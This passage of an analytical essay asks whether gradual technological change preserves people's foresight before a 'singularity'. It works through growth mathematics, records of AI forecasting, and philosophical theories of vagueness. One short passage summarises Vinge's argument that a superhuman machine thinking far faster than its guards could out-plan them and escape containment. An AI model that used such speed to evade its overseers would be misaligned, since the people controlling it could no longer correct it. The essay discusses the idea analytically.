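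Gradual change alone does not show that people can always see a short way ahead. If their foresight covers half the time left before T, it shrinks smoothly but still reaches zero at T.

### Counting foresight in innovations

The rule that foresight covers half the time left follows if growth is hyperbolic and people can see as far ahead as the next doubling in the number of innovations. Suppose that the number of innovations so far is 1,000 divided by the number of years left before T. This number doubles each time the years left halve, so people can always see ahead for half the time left.

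They do worse if they can foresee only a fixed number of innovations, as in the earlier example of the next ten, much as a chess player thinks a certain number of moves ahead however quickly the moves come. If that number is k, and τ is the number of years left, their foresight lasts for

h = kτ² / (1,000 + kτ) years.

Close to T, this shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the time left. The table compares people who can foresee the next doubling with people who can foresee the next 100 innovations.

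| Time left before T | Innovations so far | Time until the number doubles | Time until 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 6 months | 33 days |
| 1 month | 12,000 | 15 days | 6 hours |
| 1 day | 365,000 | 12 hours | 24 seconds |

Exponential growth has no singularity, but it also shortens this kind of foresight, though never to zero. If there are 100 innovations at the start and their number doubles every five years, the next 100 take five years to arrive. Fifty years after the start, the next 100 take less than three days, which few people would consider seeing ahead.

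Lorrey expected people's foresight to grow along with their intelligence. On the hyperbolic curve, it would have to grow enormously. One year before T, people would need to foresee 1,000 innovations to see six months ahead. Seven months before T, they would need to foresee about 10,000, and six months before T, no finite number would be enough. Real growth would presumably level off before T, but people might not know when.

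People might need machines to keep up. Chislenko expected change to outpace unaided humans, but thought research conglomerates might have increasingly accurate models of the whole system. A few institutions could then foresee what was coming after almost everyone else had lost track. Whether this is enough for step 3 depends on whether "people" means everyone or only some people, and on whether the institutions share what they know.

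### Foresight and the time needed to respond

A warning's usefulness depends on what people can do in the time it gives them. With a day's notice of a flood, they can leave a town but not build a sea wall. Suppose a response takes time L. If foresight covers half the time left before T, people have less than L of warning after T − 2L. For example, a government that needs two years to pass a law can prepare for newly foreseen events until four years before T. After that, each new law comes too late for the event that prompted it, even though people can still see ahead.

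Two years would be quick for a major law. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators eventually added rules for general-purpose AI models that the original proposal lacked.

A guaranteed minimum of foresight doesn't solve this problem. If people can always see exactly six months ahead, no singularity ever blocks their view. They have plenty of time for a response that takes a week, but they will always be too late with one that takes a year.

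Responses could also get faster, especially if machines carry them out, but this creates other dangers. Vinge imagined two countries racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that whoever is first will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology, until the race ends in "final hours where very big chances are taken". Both sides can still see a few hours ahead, but that may be just enough foresight to frighten them into taking those chances.

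His argument against keeping a superhuman machine locked up also depends on relative speed. If the machine thinks a million times as fast as its guards, it can do a year's planning in 32 seconds. Even if the guards could foresee the next half-minute perfectly, they would have hardly any time to act.

Knowing early that something is possible can partly make up for not knowing when it will happen. Nobody can say when the next large earthquake will strike a city, but engineers can strengthen the buildings because they know roughly what an earthquake does. Superhuman machines are much harder to prepare for if people can't tell what the machines will do, even after decades of knowing they might come.

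Vinge doubted that foresight would help, even if governments fully understood the danger. He thought automation brought such large economic and military advantages that countries that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is a claim about politics, and better foresight might still help by giving countries time to negotiate.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

In the examples so far, people lose foresight because change speeds up. Stuart Kauffman, who introduced the idea of the adjacent possible, argues that people cannot list the next possibilities even when change is slow.

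Physicists normally begin by stating everything that could vary. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the example of seven balls on a billiard table, whose possible states a physicist can describe before anyone plays a shot. In *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, Kauffman and Roli (2024) argue that living things are different. They define the function of a part, such as the heart, as the effects that help sustain the whole organism. The part also has many other effects, one of which may become useful later. Scales that regulated the temperature of some dinosaurs evolved into flight feathers, and the lungs of lungfish evolved into swim bladders.

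Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody can deduce a new use for an object from a known one. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its sharp corners can crack open a coconut. But someone who knows only that an object is used as a paperweight can't conclude that it will crack coconuts, because the object could be a banana peel.

*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) applies the argument to technology, where an innovation is often a new use for an old object. For example, someone might tie a screwdriver to a stick and rent it out as a fishing spear for 5% of the catch. If the main possibilities include uses that nobody has thought of, step 3 can fail even when change is very slow.

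*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) calls stating certain features of evolution in advance a "provable impossibility". Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, examines when this can be proved. An event is *unpredictable* if people know what could happen but not what will. It is *unprestatable* if they can't even state in advance all the variables they would need to describe it.

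Palessandro treats a variable as a way of sorting the detailed states of a system into groups. If the number of states is finite, so is the number of ways to group them, and someone could in principle list every grouping. But there are 115,975 ways to group ten states and about 50 trillion ways to group twenty, so the list soon becomes too long to write out. A finite system can therefore be unprestatable in practice, but not in the strict mathematical sense.

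An infinite system has too many groupings to list completely, but most of them have no physical meaning. Palessandro therefore constructs a system for which people have a complete list of the relevant variables, and asks whether they can tell which ones will ever matter. The system has one visible digit and an endless row of hidden ones. At each step, it may copy a hidden digit into the visible place, and that digit then matters for predicting what comes next.

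If the system copies the hidden digits in order, anyone can say when each will matter. But if a general-purpose computation determines which digits it copies, asking whether the 500th digit will ever matter is like asking whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program. However, it is always possible to calculate which digits matter at any particular date.

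This result supports the gradualist more than it supports Kauffman, because the strict impossibility is about whether something will *ever* matter, while step 3 is only about the next few months. But a calculation that takes longer than the event itself is useless as a forecast. Kauffman could also reject Palessandro's starting point, a fixed set of physical states. *Biocosmology*, which he co-wrote, argues that nobody could derive today's living world from the laws of physics, even in principle.

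Kauffman and Roli go too far when they conclude that because nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, no mathematics based on set theory can deduce the future of living things. Mathematicians often reason about sets that no procedure can list, such as the set of all computer programs that never stop. Kauffman and Roli might answer that this set has an exact definition, whereas "the uses of a screwdriver" does not. That is a reason to define the question better, but it doesn't rule out mathematics.

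People can foresee the main possibilities without a complete list of them. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) describes the adjacent possible as unrealised but imaginable, although it also states that nobody can logically deduce the path of change. For example, someone who knows that an engine block is heavy and hard and has sharp corners may think of using it to crack open coconuts.

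People can also estimate how much novelty is coming without knowing what it will be. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) describes a walker on a network where the first visit to a point opens up new points that nobody could have foreseen. Yet the paper shows that new items appear at regular rates in real data. In a collection of Gutenberg texts, the number of different words grows roughly as the total number of words to the power 0.45, so ten times as much text contains about 2.8 times as many different words. For the labels that people gave web pages on del.icio.us, the power is 0.78, so ten times as many labels include about six times as many different ones. A forecaster could use these figures to estimate how many new words the next million words of text would contain.

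Kauffman's argument shows that gradual change cannot guarantee foresight, especially of a technology's consequences, which depend on what people find to do with it. But the argument applies to stone axes as much as to AI. If a possibility that nobody could list in advance were enough for a singularity, stone axes would have brought one about too.

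## How far ahead forecasters have actually seen

Checking old forecasts is a more direct way to test whether people can predict the near future. AI suits this test because forecasters have been putting dates and probabilities on its progress for about ten years, and some of those dates have passed.

For each event, we can look for three dates: when people first discussed it as possible, when forecasters first called it likely, and when it happened. "Likely" here means that the typical forecaster gave it at least an even chance of happening by the date it actually happened. The warning time is the period between the second and third dates. If the typical forecaster never gave it even odds, people had no warning in this sense, although someone who said 20% was better prepared than someone who said 1%.

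The date when someone first discussed a development is the weakest evidence of foresight, because people have suggested that almost everything is possible, and hardly anyone keeps a list of the possibilities that never came about.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, a name researchers first gave to the most accurate 2% of people in an earlier tournament on world politics.

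The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers when the forecasts were checked. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
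|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2019, computer scientists announced a challenge to build an AI system that could win a gold medal. Yet in 2022, less than three years before an AI reached that standard, superforecasters put the chance of it happening that soon at about 2.3%.

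The superforecasters' four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four, because one mistake about the general pace of AI would be enough to cause them all. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But if the other three scores were certain in any world where AI won the medal, the chance of all four outcomes was 2.3%.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

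Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. These results give the gradualist some support, since the near future is easy to foresee when it looks much like the present, but they give less support when the trend changes.

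### Surveys and expert panels

Researchers have long doubted whether AI experts can predict AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first large survey of AI researchers, mentions a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It also gives reasons for hope. Progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a random individual's.

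In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they badly underestimated progress and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, though they still came closer than the AI experts.

Researchers' longer forecasts have shifted considerably between surveys. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later they moved that date to 2047. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave an even later median date, about 2054, for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize.

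In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of 339 experts. Most of their forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

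LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about a year later.

The question's terms may explain part of this apparent failure, because some of the panel were forecasting how long the Clay institute would take to recognise a solution as well as what AI could do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland noticed that the institute recognises a solution no sooner than two years after publication. A proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027, so he lowered his forecast for that date to 2%. The only earlier prize had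 taken seven years, which could reasonably lower the 2030 figure too.

Still, their written reasons show that many also misjudged what AI could do. Sceptics argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems need new concepts that existing kinds of AI could not produce. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. More optimistic panellists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. A rival company solved one 20 months after he said this.

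Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030, said his forecast depended mostly on how seriously to take Hassabis. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues find the same pattern across all their questions: about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So some people expected the event, but a reader in 2025 had no reliable way to identify them. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risks.

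Todd joined the LEAP panel himself and has scored several of its forecasts. His results mix his own predictions with other people's:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
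| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most panellists) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the two tests, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. He gives two explanations. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would continue at a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores, failing to see that on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

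Company leaders were the only group that Todd found too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been quite accurate. But Todd covers only about 18 months, when progress was fast, and a group that always predicts fast progress will look accurate in such a period.

### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science.

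Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for either result in the year before it came. There are thousands of open problems, and forecasting sites cover only the most famous. The closest substitute is a bet about mathematical research in general.

In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, a number theory paper as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and collect $250 if he won, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He would profit on average only if his chance of losing was below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI published ten new mathematical results. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

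Litt's account of his mistake is more useful than the odds. He had assumed that a machine would have to do mathematics roughly as people do, so that if it could write one *Annals* paper it could write any of them. He was right about what the models could not do. In August they still lacked many human skills, and what they did well was a small part of what mathematicians do. But he had not expected them to be so far ahead of people in other ways that they could often do without the missing skills.

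Forecasters had discussed the possibility of AI proving the Riemann hypothesis for much longer, starting at least 12 years before the proof. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that turns the solar system into computing equipment when someone asks it to prove the hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the critic Gary Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee in September 2024 for suggesting that AI might solve it.

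Forecasters did not expect a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the central estimate was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and had moved to 2035 a few days before the announcement on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

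Forecasters could hardly have seen the route to the proof. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, published a timeline that runs 41 days, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. The proof was complete for the last four days before it was announced, while the public estimate still put it nine years away. Anyone who knew of the work inside Anthropic had better foresight than every forecaster outside it. This is the difficulty that laboratories pose for the gradualist argument as a whole.

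Within a week of the proof, traders raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028 from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the new price an overreaction. As the gradualist says, a moving observer learns from each event, but a forecast that rises tenfold in a week was unreliable either before or after the rise.

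### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

Benchmarks allow a closer look because they produce many scores instead of one event. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players must work out for themselves. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which is the fairer comparison with March, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

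Todd's point about low scores helps explain how this can surprise people. Suppose a model starts at 1% and its odds of solving a game double every month. Its monthly scores are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 39, 56 and 72%. Halfway through the eight months, it still fails six games out of seven. The real scores may not have followed this path, but someone who watched only the percentage could easily have thought in July that the test would remain difficult for years.

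Something similar had happened with the first version of ARC-AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and that many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. By 2026, a forecaster who remembered this had good reason to expect AI to beat ARC-AGI-3 quickly. But the test was new, so no one could have forecast its November scores more than eight months ahead.

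### Machines as forecasters

AI might also help people see further ahead by making forecasts for them. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

It took less than one. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a probable tie on the institute's own benchmark. Metaculus runs a separate series in which a team of its professional forecasters competes with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

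| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to show that either team was better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

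Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In September, AI systems took both. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, so luck matters a good deal. But de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

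The simplest method, extending the trend in past scores, worked here. It had predicted that AI would overtake the best people in 2026 or 2027. When progress is measurable and steady, people can forecast at least a year ahead. There was no such trend to extend for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew what test score would correspond to proving it.

Matching the best forecasters does not mean forecasting further ahead than they do. In the spring series, Metaculus had the bots and professionals answer 297 questions between January and mid-April about events that would be settled by May, so nobody forecast more than five months ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that a machine relying on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while a good human forecaster knows when to ignore the news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an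 interest in the answer, but its point about short-term questions applies to all these contests.

AI has clearly made forecasts cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas almost anyone can get an answer from an AI forecaster. This should narrow the gap in foresight between a few well-informed institutions and everyone else. Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well AI handles other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A government deciding what to do needs answers to such questions more than it needs the odds of the election.

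Claude's forecast of the Riemann proof was worse than the public's. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its largest error was not considering why anyone was asking, since the question itself was a hint that the proof might already exist.

### Known possibilities and missed dates

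People had thought of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis more than a decade before it happened, but a week before, they still had the date wrong by years. The same was true of the olympiad medal and the Millennium problems. This is nearly the reverse of the gradualist's view that people foresee the near future clearly and the distant future poorly. If step 3 means only that people can list the main possibilities, these cases support it, but gradual change did little to help them, since they had made the list long before the change began.

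Forecasters have been poor at timing single achievements but much better at timing general trends. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) reviews that essay in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that most of its technical forecasts held up over the five years. As Kokotajlo predicted, language models became chatbots, then learned to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then became agents. *AI 2027* has also been fairly accurate on technology. Todd quotes one estimate that events have moved at about 70 to 90% of the speed it predicted.

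The social and political consequences of AI were harder to forecast. Kokotajlo expected a large surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and chatbots that changed people's politics, and he has said he was mostly wrong about these. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo concludes that politics and culture are much harder to forecast than technology, and will increasingly determine how AI affects the world. Two works with overlapping authors are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social effects are unpredictable.

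Forecasters did get one important consequence right. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. But they were predicting very little change, and a simple rule could match forecasts of that kind in the 2022 tournament.

Forecasters remain very uncertain about AI's larger consequences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026 the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for something less important than electricity. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rating had risen by only 0.2 of a level. The panel's median date for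 artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2050.

People can name an event in advance as a warning sign and still be unsure what it means when it happens. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that if an AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Now that an AI has proved it, Häggström takes the proof as a sign that machines may be within months of improving themselves. Williams thinks he may be right, but that the ability might instead extend little beyond mathematics and programming, so a machine could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

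### Whether the horizon has shortened

Forecasters failed to foresee the olympiad medal three years ahead, the Navier–Stokes proof one year ahead and the Riemann proof a few days ahead. These misses are consistent with a foresight horizon that is shrinking towards zero, but they don't establish one, because the three intervals depend on when somebody happened to ask. Missing an event three years ahead shows only that the horizon for that event was shorter than three years. It could have been two years or a week. To show that foresight has shortened, we would need evidence that earlier forecasters succeeded at some range, such as a year, where later ones fail on questions of similar difficulty.

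Nardo finds a different sign in two forecasts. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which one person wrote in a weekend, described a single future year by year for five years. *AI 2027* took a team months and looked ahead only about two years, yet it expressed much more uncertainty. Nardo thinks this is because politics now matters more. The forecasters may also have become more careful about stating what they don't know, which would make their forecasts vaguer but not worse.

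The answer can be almost anything, depending on which events are chosen. The proofs of 2026 are famous partly because they were surprising, so a list of famous events will contain too many surprises. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the opposite bias. It collects the loudest public predictions, so a reader would conclude that people expect far too much of AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only the one about an olympiad medal had come true. The four misses included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

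Larger samples look more reassuring. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions on four platforms, forecast hours to years ahead. Events generally happened about as often as predicted, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some of the areas that matter most. Forecasters who give 10% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect five of them to happen, and the superforecasters' 10% for another Millennium problem could have been one of those five.

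A fair comparison would ask similar people in different years the same kinds of questions, looking equally far ahead. It would also need many questions. Reliably detecting a drop in forecasters' one-year success rate from 50% to 40%, for example, would take nearly 400 independent questions from each period, and the 2022 tournament has 38 settled questions so far. The comparison would need even more if the answers depend on one another, as they do when the pace of AI affects them all.

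## Whether a boundary without a sharp edge can be crossed

The forecasting record does not rule out that people will always have some foresight. Suppose they will, and that innovations arrive separately and spread slowly, as the gradualist claims. Whether a singularity would then be impossible depends on how strictly we define one.

If a singularity is a date past which nobody can foresee anything, and people always have at least six months of foresight, then nobody can cross it. But few people use the word so strictly. In a looser sense, people have crossed a singularity when the world has gone beyond most of what somebody at an earlier date could have foreseen. Hanson described foresight as fading into a fog. A fog has no exact edge, but the gradualist needs a further argument to show that nobody can ever enter it.

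### One more day

The extra step is that one day of gradual change is too little to take anyone across. Written as a proof by induction, the argument is:

1. On day 0, people have not crossed the singularity.
2. For any day n, if people have not crossed it by day n, they have not crossed it by day n + 1.
3. So people never cross it.

Day 0 can be 1 January 2006 if we judge events by what people could foresee then. The second line seems as safe as the first, because if people in 2006 could have foreseen Monday's world, it is hard to believe they could not have foreseen Tuesday's.

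This argument has the form of the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the paradox requires a series of cases, each only slightly different from the next, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last.

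The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* applies this kind of reasoning to age. A one-day-old human being is a child. Anyone who is a child at n days old is still a child a day later. So someone who is 36,500 days old, or almost 100, is a child. The same reasoning implies that nobody ever grows old, which is false. The reasoning must therefore be faulty, and the gradualist can't use it to argue that a singularity can't be crossed.

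The logician George Boolos pointed out that we can see the second line is absurd without working through all the days. If we accept it for every n, we must accept that if a one-day-old is a child, so is a 100-year-old. Applied to the singularity, it implies that if people had not crossed it in 2006, they will not have crossed it by the year 3000, whatever happens in between.

The reasoning also works backwards. Suppose that people in the year 3000 are clearly past the singularity. One day less can't make the difference, so people were already past it the day before. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that people were past it in 2006, and even in the Stone Age. A believer in the singularity could therefore use gradual change to argue that it has already happened.

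However, the failure of the induction doesn't show that people *will* cross a singularity. We know the argument about age goes wrong because we have met old people, but a gradualist can deny that the world will ever be clearly past what people in 2006 could have foreseen. Small steps don't always add up to a large change. If a child grows ten centimetres this year and half as much each year as the year before, she will grow less than 20 centimetres in total and may never be tall. The gradualist therefore has to show that the total change stays small, and the size of the daily steps is not evidence of that.

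### Three theories of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the sorites paradox, and their theories have different implications for the claim that people have crossed the singularity. To compare them, suppose we could measure what share of the world's important developments would have surprised a well-informed person from 2006. The share rises steadily by five percentage points a year, from 45% at the start of 2021 to 70% in 2026 and 95% in 2031. Everyone agrees that people have not crossed the singularity while the share is below 50%, and that they have once it is above 90%. In between, from 2022 to 2030, competent speakers disagree or hesitate.

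*Epistemicism* holds that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. Its best-known defender, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016), writes that there really is a grain whose removal ends the heap, but people have no way of recognising it. On this view, the second line of the induction is false, and people crossed the singularity on one of the 2,922 days between 2022 and 2030, though nobody will ever know which day it was.

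Williamson's theory also explains why the false second line of the induction is so tempting. He argues that knowledge of such matters needs a margin for error. If people were going to cross the boundary tomorrow, someone who judged today that they had not yet crossed it would be right only by luck, and so would not know it. So if anyone *knows* that people have not crossed the boundary by today, people will not have crossed it by tomorrow either. This is true, but it is easy to confuse with the second line, which omits the condition that anyone knows.

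An epistemicist can also describe the mistake in terms of probability. If every day of those eight years is equally likely to be the boundary, each has a chance of about 1 in 2,900. It is reasonable to ignore such a small chance for any particular day. But someone who rounds it down to zero for every day has concluded that none of them is the boundary, even though the chances add up to one.

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary words have such exact boundaries. Williamson thinks the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. This is harder to accept for "singularity" than for "heap", because people have used "singularity" for only a few decades and in at least nine senses.

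*Supervaluationism*, whose classic statement is *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975), treats a vague word as incomplete in meaning. On this view, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words exact, and false if it is false under every one. In the example, we could make "crossed the singularity" exact by choosing any threshold from 50% to 90%. In 2026, when the share is 70%, people have crossed the singularity if the threshold is 60% but not if it is 80%. So the claim that they have crossed it is neither true nor false.

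By 2031 the claim is true under every threshold. It is also true that there was a first day on which people had crossed, because each threshold gives one. But different thresholds give different days, so no particular day can truly be called the first. Fine concludes that the second line of the induction is false, even though nobody can name a day on which it fails. Critics object that if it is true that some day was the first, it should be true of a particular day. Fine later gave up the theory for another.

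The third approach gives statements *degrees of truth* from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). In the example, the claim that people have crossed the singularity could rise evenly from 0 at the start of 2022 to 1 at the start of 2030, making it half true at the start of 2026. The claim that they have *not* crossed it then becomes about 0.00034 less true each day. In the logic that the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz developed, if B is less true than A, the statement "if A, then B" falls short of complete truth by the difference. Each daily step in the induction is therefore true to a degree of about 0.99966. Over 2,922 steps, the shortfalls add up, so the induction starts with a completely true statement and ends with a completely false one.

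This is an attractive account of how gradual change misleads people, but Williamson objects that it gives the wrong answer about combined statements. If someone removes matching grains from two identical heaps of sand until "there is a heap" is half true of each, the usual rules make it half true that there is a heap on the right and none on the left. That should be completely false, because the two are still identical.

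| Start of year | Share of developments that would surprise someone from 2006 | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | Not crossed | Not crossed | 0 |
| 2026 | 70% | Either crossed or not, but nobody can know which | Neither true nor false that people have crossed | 0.5 |
| 2031 | 95% | Crossed | Crossed | 1 |

If two people argued in 2026 about whether they had crossed the singularity, an epistemicist would think one of them was right by luck. A supervaluationist would think neither had said anything true, and someone who believed in degrees of truth would think each was half right. But all three accept that people can be clearly on one side in 2021 and clearly on the other side in 2031.

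The limits of 50% and 90% are too exact, since it is also vague where the *clear* cases begin. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for most theories of vagueness. In the case of the singularity, people may not even be able to say when the doubtful period started.

A gradualist could instead accept the paradox. The philosopher Peter Unger once argued that vague words such as "child" apply to nothing, although it is useful to talk as if they did. On this view, nobody ever crosses a singularity for the same reason that nobody has ever been a child, and that reason isn't specific to technology.

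### Definitions with a sharp edge

The gradualist's conclusion holds if a singularity is sudden by definition. Suppose a singularity must be a day on which people's foresight falls from at least six months to nothing. If foresight changes only a little from one day to the next, no such day can occur. This argument doesn't use induction, and nothing in the definition is vague.

However, the definition must require a sudden fall in foresight, not just an exact date. If foresight always covers half the time left before T, as in an earlier example, it shrinks smoothly but still runs out on a definite day.

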